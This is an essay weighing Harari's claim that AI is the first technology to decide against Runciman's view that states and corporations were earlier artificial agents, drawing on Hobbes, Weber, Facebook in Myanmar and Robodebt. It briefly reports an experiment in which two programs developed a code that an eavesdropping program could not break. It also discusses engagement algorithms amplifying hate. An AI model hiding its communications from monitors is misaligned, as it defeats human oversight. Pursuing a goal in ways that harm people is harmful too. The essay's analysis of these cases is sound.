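# Is AI the First Nonhuman Agent, or the Third after States and Corporations?

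## Two claims about what AI is

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which once required human judgement. There are two well-known accounts of what kind of thing AI is. The historian Yuval Noah Harari holds that it is the first technology that makes decisions itself, whereas people made all the decisions about earlier technologies such as printing presses and atom bombs. The political theorist David Runciman holds that people began building artificial agents about four centuries ago, when they created modern states and business corporations. These still dominate the world, and AI is a recent addition to them.

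An agent, in the loosest sense, is something that acts towards ends. A tool is something whose use somebody else decides. A carpenter is clearly an agent and a hammer a tool, but authors disagree about what else an agent needs. Some say it must choose between courses of action, and others say it must have beliefs or a mind. An artificial agent is an agent that people made, and Runciman uses the term for states, corporations and AI systems.

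The disagreement matters because it affects how much we can learn from the past. Harari told a London audience on 5 October 2026 that "we haven't seen anything like it before", in a conversation The Nerve published as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). Runciman wrote of the same prospect in *The Handover* (2023) that "we have lived this story before".

### From a tool that decides to an agent

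Harari has worded his claim about AI differently over the years. At the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat that could wipe us out*). He contrasted AI with the atom bomb, because a human, not the bomb, decided to bomb Hiroshima.

A year later, Harari wrote in *Nexus* (2024, updated in 2025) that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent," he wrote. He argues that people still decided how to use earlier inventions, however powerful, because knives and bombs cannot process information. AI can, so it can replace the person who used to decide. As present-day examples, he says computers already decide whether someone gets a mortgage or a job, or goes to prison.

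That sentence in *Nexus* credits AI with two abilities, making decisions and creating ideas, and Harari does not always distinguish them in his illustrations. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he uses the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. This example concerns creating ideas. A program can approve loans without creating anything, and it can write a symphony without deciding anything about anybody. Evidence that AI can compose is therefore weak evidence that it can make decisions of the kind that worry Harari.

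He has since kept to the wording of *Nexus* but varied the examples. "An atom bomb could not decide who to bomb; AI can", he told Bruce Edwards in an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine in December 2024. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, he described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). By October 2026 he had shortened the claim to "AIs are agents, not tools", and The Nerve recorded him defining a tool as "something in our hands that empowers us".

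The shift from 2023 to 2024 is larger than it looks. Calling AI the first tool that decides still classes it with knives and bombs, though with a property they lack, whereas calling it an agent puts it in a different category. Under the definition of October 2026, the phrase of September 2023 nearly contradicts itself, since a tool that makes its own decisions is no longer fully under anyone's control. And once AI counts as an agent, people will ask which other human creations do too. Bombs and printing presses are easy to rule out, but states and companies are much harder.

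### Runciman's older machines

Runciman opens his book by describing states and corporations as superhuman machines that people built for their own convenience and can no longer be sure of controlling. He names these "strange creatures" only after the description, which reads like one of AI. People created the modern state from the seventeenth century on and the modern corporation in the eighteenth and nineteenth. States such as the United Kingdom and India, and corporations such as BP, Tata and Amazon, are stronger than any person and have a longer reach. Runciman defines them by their agency, which he describes as "their ability to act in the world".

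He raises the obvious objection that states and corporations consist of human beings, and he grants that they are not purely mechanical. But he replies that such an organisation can run regardless of who staffs it or where people set it up. There seems to be a blueprint that can be used in different places. He points out that Denmark and South Korea have both grown rich despite having little else in common, so they must share something. The modern forms spread much as a machine does when a factory makes copies of it.

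This ability to spread by copying also explains where Runciman starts counting. He knows that the Catholic Church, a corporate body, is about two thousand years old, and that Rome lasted longer than any state that exists today. He asks whether ancient Rome was a robot too and answers no, because he thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with their own ancestors. That is a judgement about which similarities matter. Someone who thinks the medieval Church was already an artificial agent can accept nearly everything else in *The Handover* and still put AI fourth or fifth, so calling AI the "third" artificial agent, after states and corporations, is a loose count.

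Runciman himself counts singularities rather than agents. Futurists use the term "the Singularity" for a coming time when advances in machines change what it means to be human. Runciman says one has already happened. In the past two centuries, economic growth rose sharply after millennia of being close to flat, life expectancy more than doubled, and schooling and leisure, once the privileges of a few, spread widely. He calls this change the First Singularity, and AI may bring the second.

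The name is bolder than the causal claim behind it. Runciman lists other labels people have for the same transformation (the scientific revolution, the Industrial Revolution, capitalism, globalisation, luck) and says only that modern states and corporations "facilitated it". The growth figures are consistent with that, but they do not show how much of the growth came from states and companies and how much from steam engines or clean water. His point about sequence is easier to accept. Building the thinking machines took the power of states and corporations, so the older artificial agents made the newer one as well as preceding it.

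Others had drawn the comparison before him. Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as an artificial man. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), the historian of science George Dyson interpreted Hobbes's state as a distributed artificial organism, more like the computer networks of the coming century than the stand-alone machines of the twentieth. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross called corporations old, slow AIs. The same year, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that the runaway superintelligence technology executives feared looked a lot like the companies they ran. The computer designer Danny Hillis has described nation states and corporations as the first machine intelligences.

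Runciman does not go that far. "It's a nice idea, but it doesn't fit", he says of treating Hobbes's state as an AI. Hobbes never gave the state an intelligence of its own, and in Runciman's view it is no smarter than the people in it. He says it has "superagency", meaning that it makes human sorts of decisions with consequences far beyond anything one human being could bring about. The slogan that corporations were the first AIs therefore covers both the claim that large organisations already think and the claim that they act, which Runciman holds at least about the state.

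### Have they answered each other?

Runciman seems to have responded to Harari only on an earlier book, *Homo Deus*, which he reviewed for the Guardian in 2016. Boing Boing's *Sapiens author says the uncoupling of intelligence and consciousness means the end of humanity* (2016) quoted the review that August. History News Network published a longer extract as *Yuval Noah Harari's new book, "Homo Deus," claims data will destroy human freedom*, in which Runciman already argues that not everything in Harari's story is new, because the modern state "is really just another data-processing machine". Harari was also the guest on the first episode of Runciman's podcast, *Talking Politics*, that September. Catherine Carr (2016), who posted it, listed consciousness, intelligence and Donald Trump among the topics. Runciman returned to the recording four years later in Talking Politics' *Revisiting Yuval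 Harari* (2020).

They appear not to have responded to each other directly about *The Handover* or *Nexus*. The closest thing to a reply is a passage on legal persons in Harari's Davos talk, though he names no opponent. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Harari said that corporations are legal persons in many countries, as are some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. He thinks this personhood has been a fiction until now. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, buys another firm, he said, human executives or shareholders make the decision, whereas AI systems "can actually make decisions by themselves" (Digital Watch transcript).

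If that is right, corporations were not making decisions before AI. But Harari asserted it in only a couple of sentences, and it seems to conflict with his own prologue. There, looking back on *Homo Deus*, he says that animals, states and markets are all information networks, which absorb data from their surroundings, make decisions and release data back. He may mean "decide" more loosely when he writes about states, or he may think that a network can decide only through the people in it, but he does not specify which in the prologue.

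### Acting, deciding and thinking

Both authors blur the meanings of three words that are worth distinguishing. To act is to bring something about in the world, which doesn't require thought. Runciman's example is a thermostat, which turns on the heating "with no knowledge of what it is doing or why". Thought without action is also possible, as when a group of mathematicians works on a hard problem together without changing anything in the world.

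Groups of people can be divided in the same way. Runciman describes a management training exercise in which a team has to cross an imaginary river, using a few sheets of paper as islands. The team must form a kind of bridge, which he calls the collective body, and agree on a plan, which he calls the collective mind. The slaves who built the pyramids supplied the body but had no say in the plan. A board of directors can do all the planning and leave the physical work to others.

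Deciding is harder to define. Roughly, it means settling on one course when others were open, but it is unclear how much that requires. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms up. If deciding only means acting differently according to incoming information, then the thermostat decides, and AI was not the first to do so. If deciding requires an understanding of what is at stake, it is an open question whether AI does it at all. Harari needs a meaning somewhere in between. *Nexus* points towards one when it describes processing information and making "independent" decisions, but it is unclear how "independent" distinguishes AI from the thermostat, since a householder picked the thermostat's temperature and somebody at a bank picked what its lending program should look for.

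Harari is more careful about saying that AI thinks than those who report him. Taylor changed his remark about making decisions into one about an "ability to think for itself". At Davos, Harari said that whether AI can think is an open question, and that the answer depends on what "think" means. He said AI already thinks better than many people if thinking means putting words in order, but that there is no evidence so far that it has feelings such as pain, fear or love, if thinking includes those. Runciman made a similar distinction between intelligence and consciousness in his review of *Homo Deus*. He wrote that Google's search engine has no beliefs or desires, but can work out what people want before they know it themselves.

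Harari agrees that there is no sign that AI feels anything but says that it makes decisions anyway, so the popular objection that AI doesn't really feel anything doesn't answer him. Runciman says that states act, and the popular objection that a state has no brain doesn't answer that claim either.

### "First" and "third"

"First technology to decide", "first nonhuman agent" and "third artificial agent" are different claims, though they can sound like rival answers to one question. Each could be true or false regardless of the others.

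Harari claims that AI is the first technology to decide, comparing it with knives, printing presses and bombs. The claim looks strong against those examples, though the thermostat is an awkward case. States and corporations are counterexamples only if they are technologies and if they themselves decide, rather than only the people inside them. Harari can't easily deny that they are technologies, because the passage in *Nexus* is about "all previous human inventions", and a limited company is clearly a human invention.

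The claim that AI is the first nonhuman agent is much larger, and Harari's wording does not commit him to it. In the guest post he warns about releasing "millions of non-human agents", which does not imply that they would be the first. Taken literally, the claim is false on any broad notion of agency, since a wolf that hunts is a nonhuman agent. It is worth arguing about only if "agent" means an agent that people made, in which case states and corporations are again candidates for having come earlier.

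In summary, Runciman's position is that AI is the third artificial agent, after states and corporations. The thermostat is a problem for this position too. If acting is enough for agency, the thermostat is an artificial agent, and AI is far from the third. Runciman must therefore require more than action, and he does distinguish groups that "unthinkingly make things happen" from groups that act with purpose. He then has to explain how a state or a company comes to have a purpose over and above the purposes of its members.

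Harari and Runciman could both be right if ministers and directors do all the deciding and the state or the company does the acting. AI would then be the third kind of artificial agent and also the first that decides for itself. Runciman sometimes allows for this, as when he writes that the state's decision-making "will be recognisably human". But he also calls states and corporations "collective decision-making machines", and if a company can reach a decision that none of its people made, then AI was not the first invention to decide.

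## Harari's argument that bureaucracies do not decide and AI does

Harari sees AI as a break with the past because he thinks no earlier invention had any effect until a person had taken in the information and acted on it. He calls people and the things that link them information networks, and he describes the history of these networks as a series of chains, each of which includes a human mind.

### A person in every chain

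The oldest chains ran directly from person to person. Harari writes that personal ties cannot hold together more than a few hundred people, and that our species got past this limit with stories. Strangers could cooperate if they knew the same story, as the 1.4 billion members of the Catholic Church do. But a story has an effect only when someone hears it, believes it, and acts on it, for example by giving to the poor or joining a crusade.

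In an extract copied out in Bajaj's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari uses land ownership to explain the change that written documents later brought. In a village without writing, a field was yours if your neighbours agreed that it was and kept their goats off it. A distant king could not remember who owned each field in hundreds of villages. Written records let him keep track, but only if somebody could find the right one. Harari argues that bureaucracy solved that problem by dividing the world into drawers and fixing which document goes into which. Wink (2025) notes that the word means rule by the writing desk. A bureaucracy is an organisation that rules by written records, fixed procedures and offices whose holders can be replaced. A tax record can ruin a farmer only after an official takes it out of the drawer, reads it and sends a collector.

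Printed books also need readers. Presses spread *The Hammer of the Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters, but people had to believe it before they burned anyone as a witch. Even the Bible needed people to choose its contents and interpret it, which gave power to the rabbis and church councils who did both. Harari compares the councils' choice of texts to a recommendation list, and thinks those who drew up the list had more power than those who wrote the texts.

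A computer can receive information, judge it and pass it on with no person in between. Harari's purest example is an experiment at the research group Google Brain. Two programs, Alice and Bob, had to exchange secret messages while another program, Eve, tried to read them. After about fifteen thousand exchanges, Alice and Bob had developed a code that Eve could not break, although the engineers had taught them nothing about encryption. In a more troubling example, a woman's headscarf slipped while she was loading shopping into her car in Iran, and she received a message that the authorities had impounded the car for fifteen days. Harari says such messages go out within seconds, which leaves no time for an official to review them.

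### What counts as deciding

Harari gives his plainest test for telling an agent from a tool in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a conversation with the magazine editor Nathan Gardels. The test is who chooses what the invention does. Harari argues that people choose what a press or a bomb does, whereas AI starts to choose for itself.

A thermostat would pass that test alone, since it turns on the heating with nobody in the room. *Nexus* contains a stricter test, in a reply to readers who object that engineers wrote the code and executives chose the business model. Harari answers that soldiers make independent decisions even though genes shape them and they follow orders. Algorithms, he argues, can likewise learn things that no engineer programmed and decide things that no executive foresaw. He told Gardels that if you can anticipate everything a system will do, it isn't AI.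 Harari therefore requires both the absence of a person and a choice that nobody laid down or foresaw. The thermostat fails the second requirement because its owner knows exactly what it will do.

The choice must also serve a goal, since dice are unpredictable too but do not decide anything. Here Harari distinguishes intelligence, the ability to attain goals, from consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain and love. He thinks bacteria and plants show intelligence without consciousness, because they gather information and make complex choices about finding food and evading predators. The human brain also decides to release more adrenaline without the person's conscious involvement. An algorithm that feels nothing can therefore have the goal of keeping people on Facebook and choose how to pursue it.

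But companies and tax offices have no feelings either, and they attain goals all the time. If a bacterium can make choices, lack of consciousness cannot be the reason a bank makes none. Harari's case against treating older institutions as decision-makers therefore has to rest entirely on the people inside those institutions.

### Facebook in Myanmar

His main example is Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, in 2016 and 2017. About three-quarters of a million Rohingya ended up in refugee camps in Bangladesh, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*. Facebook was unusually important in Myanmar. Scattered Thoughts' *0040.1* (2023), notes on Kissane's work, explains that because mobile data was heavily subsidized, most people there went online only through Facebook.

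Facebook's managers gave the algorithms the goal of increasing user engagement, which meant getting people to spend more time on the site and to click, share and comment more. The motive was commercial, because people who spent more time on the site saw more advertisements, and advertising brought in more than 98 per cent of the company's revenue, according to The New York Review of Books.

The algorithms then chose which posts to put at the top of each user's feed, which groups to suggest and which video to play next. Harari cites research estimating that 53 per cent of the videos people watched in Myanmar had started playing automatically. Posts that provoked fear or anger held people's attention, so the algorithms promoted them.

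The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints the passage in which Harari compares two Buddhist monks, Wirathu and Vithuddha. Wirathu wrote hate-filled posts, which Facebook's algorithms repeatedly recommended to hundreds of thousands of people. Vithuddha, an abbot, sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Nobody at Facebook picked Wirathu over Vithuddha. Harari concludes that the algorithms were more like newspaper editors than printing presses, and that they could have chosen to recommend sermons on compassion.

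The argument relies heavily on the phrase "could have chosen". The algorithms might have ranked sermons first, but given the same goal and the same users, they would have promoted the angry posts again, because those did more for engagement. A newspaper editor under orders to sell more copies can still decide that no sales figure justifies a front page, whereas the algorithms could not set engagement aside. They also did not need to recognise hatred as hatred, so Harari goes too far when he says that such an algorithm can decide to spread conspiracy theories "deliberately". The example does support the more modest but still important claim that software picked out posts that served a goal, and no person made that selection.

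Investigators agreed that Facebook had played a part but were more careful about how large it was. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. It also called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence offline. Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses.

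Much of the incitement had nothing to do with ranking. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes calls to annihilate the Rohingya in speeches by military officers and party politicians, in temples, in YouTube videos and in anonymous messages sent over Bluetooth in cafes. Bouie (2020) wrote in *Facebook Has Been a Disaster for the World* that Myanmar's military had used Facebook for years to incite hatred. People wrote the posts, and soldiers and mobs did the killing. The algorithms probably made matters worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

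### The company's part

The same events can be read as a corporation's decision. Kissane writes that by the time of the exodus, Meta had been receiving increasingly desperate warnings about Facebook's role for six years. During riots in Mandalay, the spokesman of Myanmar's president urgently needed to reach the company. He turned to the head of the accounting firm Deloitte in Myanmar, who tried into the night but never got through, according to Scattered Thoughts.

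Staff also made choices that pushed in the same direction as the algorithms. In 2016 they introduced Facebook's Instant Articles programme in Myanmar, which paid publishers according to clicks and views, whether or not their news was true. *Nexus* cites a study of the ten most popular websites on Facebook in the country. Legitimate media owned six of the ten in 2015, before the programme began, but only two in 2017 and none in 2018.

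Outsiders had little chance of seeing how badly moderation worked. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane discusses a disclosure by the whistleblower Frances Haugen about Facebook as a whole. The company boasted of proactively removing over 90 per cent of the hate speech it identified, but according to internal records, it removed as little as 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech. Both figures can be true because the first covers only the hate speech Facebook identified, which could be a small share of the total.

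The warnings create a problem for Harari's argument. By his own account, an algorithm decides independently when it does something that no executive foresaw. But an executive who leaves a system running after being told that it spreads calls for violence has foreseen the general result, even without knowing which posts it will promote next. The algorithm may still have chosen Wirathu's posts, but the company made the more consequential choice to keep the system running.

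It is harder to say who in the company made that choice. Different employees may have received different warnings, and perhaps nobody ever weighed lives in Myanmar against advertising revenue. When Facebook later admitted that "we weren't doing enough", it named no one. Harari criticises that admission for shifting most of the responsibility to users, but his own account shifts some of it from the company to the software. He told Gardels that Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's other managers had not intended to spread hate, and that the algorithms they had empowered did something unexpected. That was a fair description of the early years, but it became less accurate with each warning.

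Other critics think he should not credit the software with any decision at all. *Nexus: Power is information*, a review on the city of Barcelona's website, objects that AI depends on goals set by humans and without one is as useful as a computer showing a screensaver. Harari can accept that premise, since he says only that Facebook's algorithms chose how to pursue a goal its executives had set. A shop assistant also makes decisions without setting the shop's goals. But she can refuse an order or resign, whereas the feed could not stop optimizing for engagement. The algorithm was independent only in its choice of means, which is all the independence many human officials are supposed to have.

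### Offices that run on rules

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of such officials in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He describes a modern bureaucracy as a hierarchy of offices, each with a fixed area of responsibility. Officials work from written files and apply general rules to particular cases without regard to the person concerned. Weber compared the bureaucracy to a machine and the official to a cog. Normally, only those at the top can start or stop the machine. He also discussed the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict at the bottom. He observed that judges angrily rejected this idea, perhaps because fully bureaucratic justice would come close to it.

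Weber accepted that officials sometimes use judgement, but the closer an office comes to his model, the less the person in Harari's chain contributes. In an extreme example that Harari gives, witch-hunters printed forms with standard accusations and confessions, leaving blanks for the date, the names and the signature of the accused. The person who filled in such a form was part of the chain, but someone else had already written the confession.

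The same doubt arises when people approve what a computer proposes. Harari told Gardels about a dispute over how Israel's army chose targets in Gaza. Some people he consulted said that officers bombed what the AI selected, with very little oversight. Others said that analysts checked each target thoroughly. Harari did not know whom to believe, and suspected that practice had varied during the war. A human approves the strike in both accounts, but the approval is much of a decision only if analysts have checked the target.

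Harari concedes much of this in *Nexus*. He says that biased algorithms and rigid protocols are typical bureaucratic problems, much older than computers. He describes an official tasked with increasing industrial production who may dump toxic waste in a river because the environment is another department's responsibility. The case closely resembles that of the Facebook feed, since both involve a narrow goal and a harmful method that nobody ordered. Harari can still point out that the official is a human who could have thought about the river.

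Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed that human being from the calculation of debts without using AI. Its central rule was a simple division, although a reviewer in Australian Book Review blames "flawed AI algorithms" for the scandal. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, because it determined their payments. The tax office had figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

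Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The averaging rule spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she had earned nothing, so the system calculated that the government had overpaid her. Before Robodebt, officials had treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, and if she could not, it was usually based on the average.

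When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and it faulted people rather than a computer. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit social security law. The proposal put to Cabinet the next year nevertheless said that the scheme required no new legislation, and it did not mention averaging. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the legal position. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme,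 did nothing of substance when she saw information that exposed its illegality.

Robodebt meets one of Harari's two conditions for deciding but not the other. It produced judgements about people with no person in between. If that is enough, a government used simple arithmetic to build a machine that decided hundreds of thousands of people owed money. If a decision must also be one that nobody laid down, Robodebt decided nothing, because officials had chosen the rule and could have worked out its results by hand. Harari needs this stricter condition to claim that AI is new.

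But the stricter condition excludes some of his own examples. The Iranian system may use AI to spot an uncovered head, but the state had already defined the offence and set the penalty. A bank's program that rejects everyone below a fixed income is no more independent than Robodebt was. Such systems can do great harm, but they are not evidence of a new kind of agent. The Facebook feed is better evidence, because its managers had not specified what it would promote.

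### Humans on the board

Harari responds to the example of corporations by saying that they "still have humans on their boards" and do not act independently. He makes this argument in a statement against giving AI legal personhood, which HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* reproduces. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* quotes him making the same contrast between corporations and AI, and warning that corporations run by AI would have "no human behind".

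This is a sensible point about accountability. A court can question directors and shareholders can replace them, just as the Royal Commission could question ministers and civil servants. But even if a human could have stopped something, it doesn't follow that a human decided it. Directors of a large company see only a small part of what it does, and the law and the market limit what they can do about the rest. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) suggests that corporations may already be "almost automated entities" controlled by constrained human boards. It argues that replacing the humans on a board with AI would make the corporate form neither more nor less harmful. If that is right, the humans Harari relies on make little difference to how a company behaves.

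His answer also conflicts with *Nexus*, where he insists that Facebook's algorithms made independent decisions even though executives had set their goal and could have switched them off. Facebook also had a board of human directors. If human oversight turns a company's acts into human decisions, then the feed's choices were human decisions too, and the Myanmar example fails. If it does not, then having a human board does not show that a company never decides anything itself.

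Harari could give a better reply that does not depend on boards. He could say that before computers, every link in a company was a person, so every decision had a human author, in the boardroom or at a clerk's desk. Facebook's feed was a link without a human author. That would explain why a company of clerks differs from a company with a ranking algorithm, even if both have the same directors. But this reply assumes that whatever a company decides, some person in it has decided. Robodebt makes that assumption look less obvious, because the Cabinet approved the scheme on a proposal that left out how it would work. Still, other people in the government did know, and the Commission could name some of them.

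### Companies as shared fictions

Harari's remark about boards draws on an older idea of his. In *Nexus* he distinguishes things that exist in a single mind, such as pain, from "intersubjective" things that exist between many minds, such as laws, gods, nations, corporations and currencies. Intersubjective things exist in the stories people tell one another, and the exchange of information creates them. If everyone stopped believing in a company, it would no longer exist, even though its offices would still be standing.

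Harari's view of companies as stories fits his claim that they do not decide. A story cannot read a sales report or weigh a risk, so the people who believe in it must. This view also fits his remark at Davos that corporate personhood has so far been a fiction.

It fits less well with how he talks about institutions elsewhere. His summary of *Homo Deus* says that states and markets make decisions. He told Gardels that a state, a church, an army or a corporation faces the same problem as a body, which is how to make a multitude of cells cooperate "as part of a single organism". In this comparison, the cells are individual people. We normally say that a person, rather than her cells, decides to cross the road, so if Harari means the comparison seriously, it favours the view that the organisation decides.

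One problem with the argument is that "company" has two meanings. It can mean the legal person on the register, which exists because people agree to treat it as existing, or the organisation, with its staff, files, procedures and computers. Stories may hold an organisation together, but it isn't itself a story, any more than an army is. Harari's theory of fictions therefore gives a good reason to deny that the legal person thinks or chooses, but no reason to deny that the organisation does. By his own definition, Facebook's algorithms and managers belonged to the same information network.

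Harari also expects computers to develop something like shared fictions of their own. He argues that when many computers communicate, they can create "inter-computer realities" that may become as powerful as money or nations, even though the computers believe nothing. Software that pays a company's invoices and carries out its contracts already treats the company as real in practice. If enough of a company's dealings were with such software, the company could keep operating even if very few people believed in it. Calling the company a fiction would then no longer be a reason to think that people make its decisions.

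## How a state acts as a single person

When a finance minister signs a loan agreement, people say that the country has borrowed money. Runciman's case for counting the state as an artificial agent depends on whether this describes an act by the state or is just shorthand for what ministers do. He draws on Hobbes, who explained in detail how one human being's act can become the act of a whole state.

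In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares the state to a machine. He argues that a watch has a kind of artificial life because it moves by springs and wheels, and that the human heart is itself only a spring. People can therefore build an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than a natural one, to protect them. The comparison explains why anyone would want a state, but not how thousands of separate people come to act as one. Hobbes explains that in chapters 16 and 17, using ideas from the theatre and the law.

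### Actors and authors

Hobbes points out that the word "person" comes from the Latin *persona*, the disguise or mask that an actor wore on stage. He keeps this theatrical sense when he defines a person as someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of somebody or something he represents. An advocate who speaks in court for a client represents the client much as an actor plays Agamemnon. Something without an inner life can therefore be a person in this sense, as long as somebody can play its part.

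In Hobbes's terms, the actor plays the part and the author must answer for what the actor does. In one of his examples, a master orders a servant to give money to a stranger. The servant hands over the money, but the payment counts as the master's because he authorised it. An agreement made in the master's name without his permission binds only the person who made it. The historian Quentin Skinner traces the idea to Roman law in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State* (1999). Under Roman law, a shipowner who appointed a captain had to stand by what the captain did on his behalf.

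The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the master did not act, since the servant acted for him. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs to show only that the master must take responsibility as if he had paid in person. This is a fair defence of the legal idea, but it makes attribution a rule about who is responsible for an act, who may not be the person who performed it. Runciman needs the state to do more than take responsibility.

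### From a multitude to a state

Hobbes applies these ideas to people living without a government. Each has a separate will and a right to do whatever seems necessary to stay alive, and the result is war. They do not yet form a single party that could make an agreement with a ruler, so each person makes one with every other. Each gives up the right to govern himself and authorises the same man or assembly to act for him.

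That agreement makes the man or assembly sovereign. It also turns the multitude into one person, the commonwealth or state, because a single representative speaks for everyone. When the sovereign makes a law or declares war, the act belongs to the state. Skinner stresses that the sovereign and the state are different persons. A king holds an office in which he represents the state, and the state continues after he dies.

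Hobbes had a political motive for describing the agreement this way. In the 1640s, supporters of Parliament argued that the people as a body had given the king his power and could take it back. On Hobbes's account, no such body existed before the sovereign, so it could not have set him any conditions. Hobbes adds that subjects are the authors of everything the sovereign does, so a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice is accusing himself.

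Few people would accept that today, but the mechanism can work without it. The political theorist Sean Fleming argues in *Reply to Critics by Sean Fleming (5)* that authorisation is always partial, temporary and conditional. He counts a government as authorised if a substantial number of its subjects accept it as legitimate. This makes the theory easier to apply to real states, which did not begin with an agreement among all their subjects. It also means brutal governments can qualify. Fleming thinks Argentina's last military regime probably did, in which case its atrocities were acts of Argentina, and the democratic government that followed could not disown them.

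### A debt that outlives everyone who signed it

Suppose that in 1920 a finance minister signs a mortgage on his own house and, on behalf of the state, a bond that promises to repay lenders in 2020. When he dies, the mortgage becomes a claim on his estate, but the state must still repay the bond.

Suppose a minister borrows money in 1920 by issuing a bond that falls due in 2020. By then the minister, his cabinet and everyone who voted for them are dead. A minister from a party that did not exist in 1920 repays the lenders' heirs with taxes from people who had not been born when the money was borrowed. In *A Genealogy of the State* (2013), Skinner takes up the question of who owed the money, which he draws from the legal historian F. W. Maitland. He argues that the debtor can't be the government that borrowed, because the debt survives when a government falls. It can't be the people either,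 because a large enough debt would exceed their means. He concludes that only the state lasts long enough to owe the money and eventually repay it.

The point about the people's means is weak, since a state has to get its money from people too. The argument from time is better, because it would be odd to say that the taxpayers of 2020 borrowed money before they were born. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist who built on Hobbes, wrote that the founders of states hope for benefits that will reach their children and later descendants, so they cannot intend the state to dissolve when they die.

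Human beings did all the signing, taxing and paying for the bond, so attributing their acts to the state adds no physical event. It does make the state the single debtor for the whole century, which makes the payment in 2020 the repayment of a loan rather than a gift between strangers. This affects what people do, because hardly anyone would lend money for a hundred years to a minister who was already sixty.

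Some sceptics hold that "the state" is just a name for whoever governs, a view Skinner traces to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his followers. They could explain the bond without treating the state as a person, through a rule that each government must honour its predecessors' promises. This rule would produce the same payments, so Skinner's claim that contract law cannot make sense of such debts without the person of the state seems too strong. But the rule has to specify who counts as a successor after a revolution or an invasion, which is very close to asking whether the state is still the same one. Fleming answers that a state persists as long as it has an unbroken chain of authorised representatives. He argues that Poland and Ethiopia continued to exist for years after other countries had annexed all their territory, because representatives went on speaking and acting in their names.

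A treaty can outlive its signatories in the same way, but Hobbes would have rejected that example. He thought treaties could not bind states because no higher authority existed to enforce them. Fleming has to abandon Hobbes's view of sovereignty to hold states responsible for anything. The idea of a state that keeps promises across generations therefore comes as much from later writers such as Pufendorf as from *Leviathan*.

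### Strong but no cleverer

Runciman settles on "artificial agent" as the name for what this mechanism creates, because the state's superhuman power lies in what it brings about and not in its thinking. He says the state isn't really a robot, because people can see and touch a robot, whereas the giant on the frontispiece of *Leviathan*, whose body is made of little people, is only an image. The state has something in common with an algorithm, such as a recipe, which produces food but can't be eaten.

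Hobbes believed that groups were usually stupider than their members. He lived through the English Civil War, and he thought that crowds rioted and parliaments encouraged posturing. He preferred monarchy, although inbreeding among royal families made a foolish king a real possibility. Runciman reads Hobbes's design as allowing for this, because the state needs someone in charge but that person need not be clever. If a foolish ruler declares war, the state is still at war, and its soldiers will fight unless they refuse their orders.

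Runciman gave the journalist Helen Lewis a modern example in *Lewis-Runciman transcript*. He said that when a president presses the nuclear button, something happens only because a complex organisation stands ready to carry out the order. He was replying to the idea, which people tend to hold, that a mad leader would be the cause of a nuclear war. The decision might come from just one man's bad temper, but the destruction would be far beyond anything he could cause alone.

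Attributing acts to a state does not by itself give the state power. In Hobbes's agreement, people also let the sovereign use their own power. A government in exile may still sign agreements in its state's name when it cannot collect taxes at home. But attribution and power also support each other. A state that can borrow for a century can pay for a larger army, and soldiers who regard an order as the state's may obey it even if they despise the minister who gave it.

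Runciman speaks more loosely in conversation than he writes in his book. He told Lewis that *Leviathan* opens by calling the state a robot, and that Hobbes describes it as a decision-making machine. Blake Smith goes further in *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of *The Handover*, crediting Runciman with the view that states and corporations are "artificial intelligences" and saying that Hobbes explicitly thought of the state this way. Runciman's chapter on Hobbes rejects that reading. The difference matters for the comparison with AI because a state that only multiplies a human ruler's strength is a weaker precedent for a thinking machine than a state that thinks.

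### Why Runciman leaves out Rome

Runciman refuses to count Rome as a robot, mainly because modern states are easier to copy. He argues that before modern times it was very hard to transplant a form of political life from one place to another, and he warns that even now it is harder than it looks. He compares Rome to the mainframe computers of the last century and modern states to today's deep learning.

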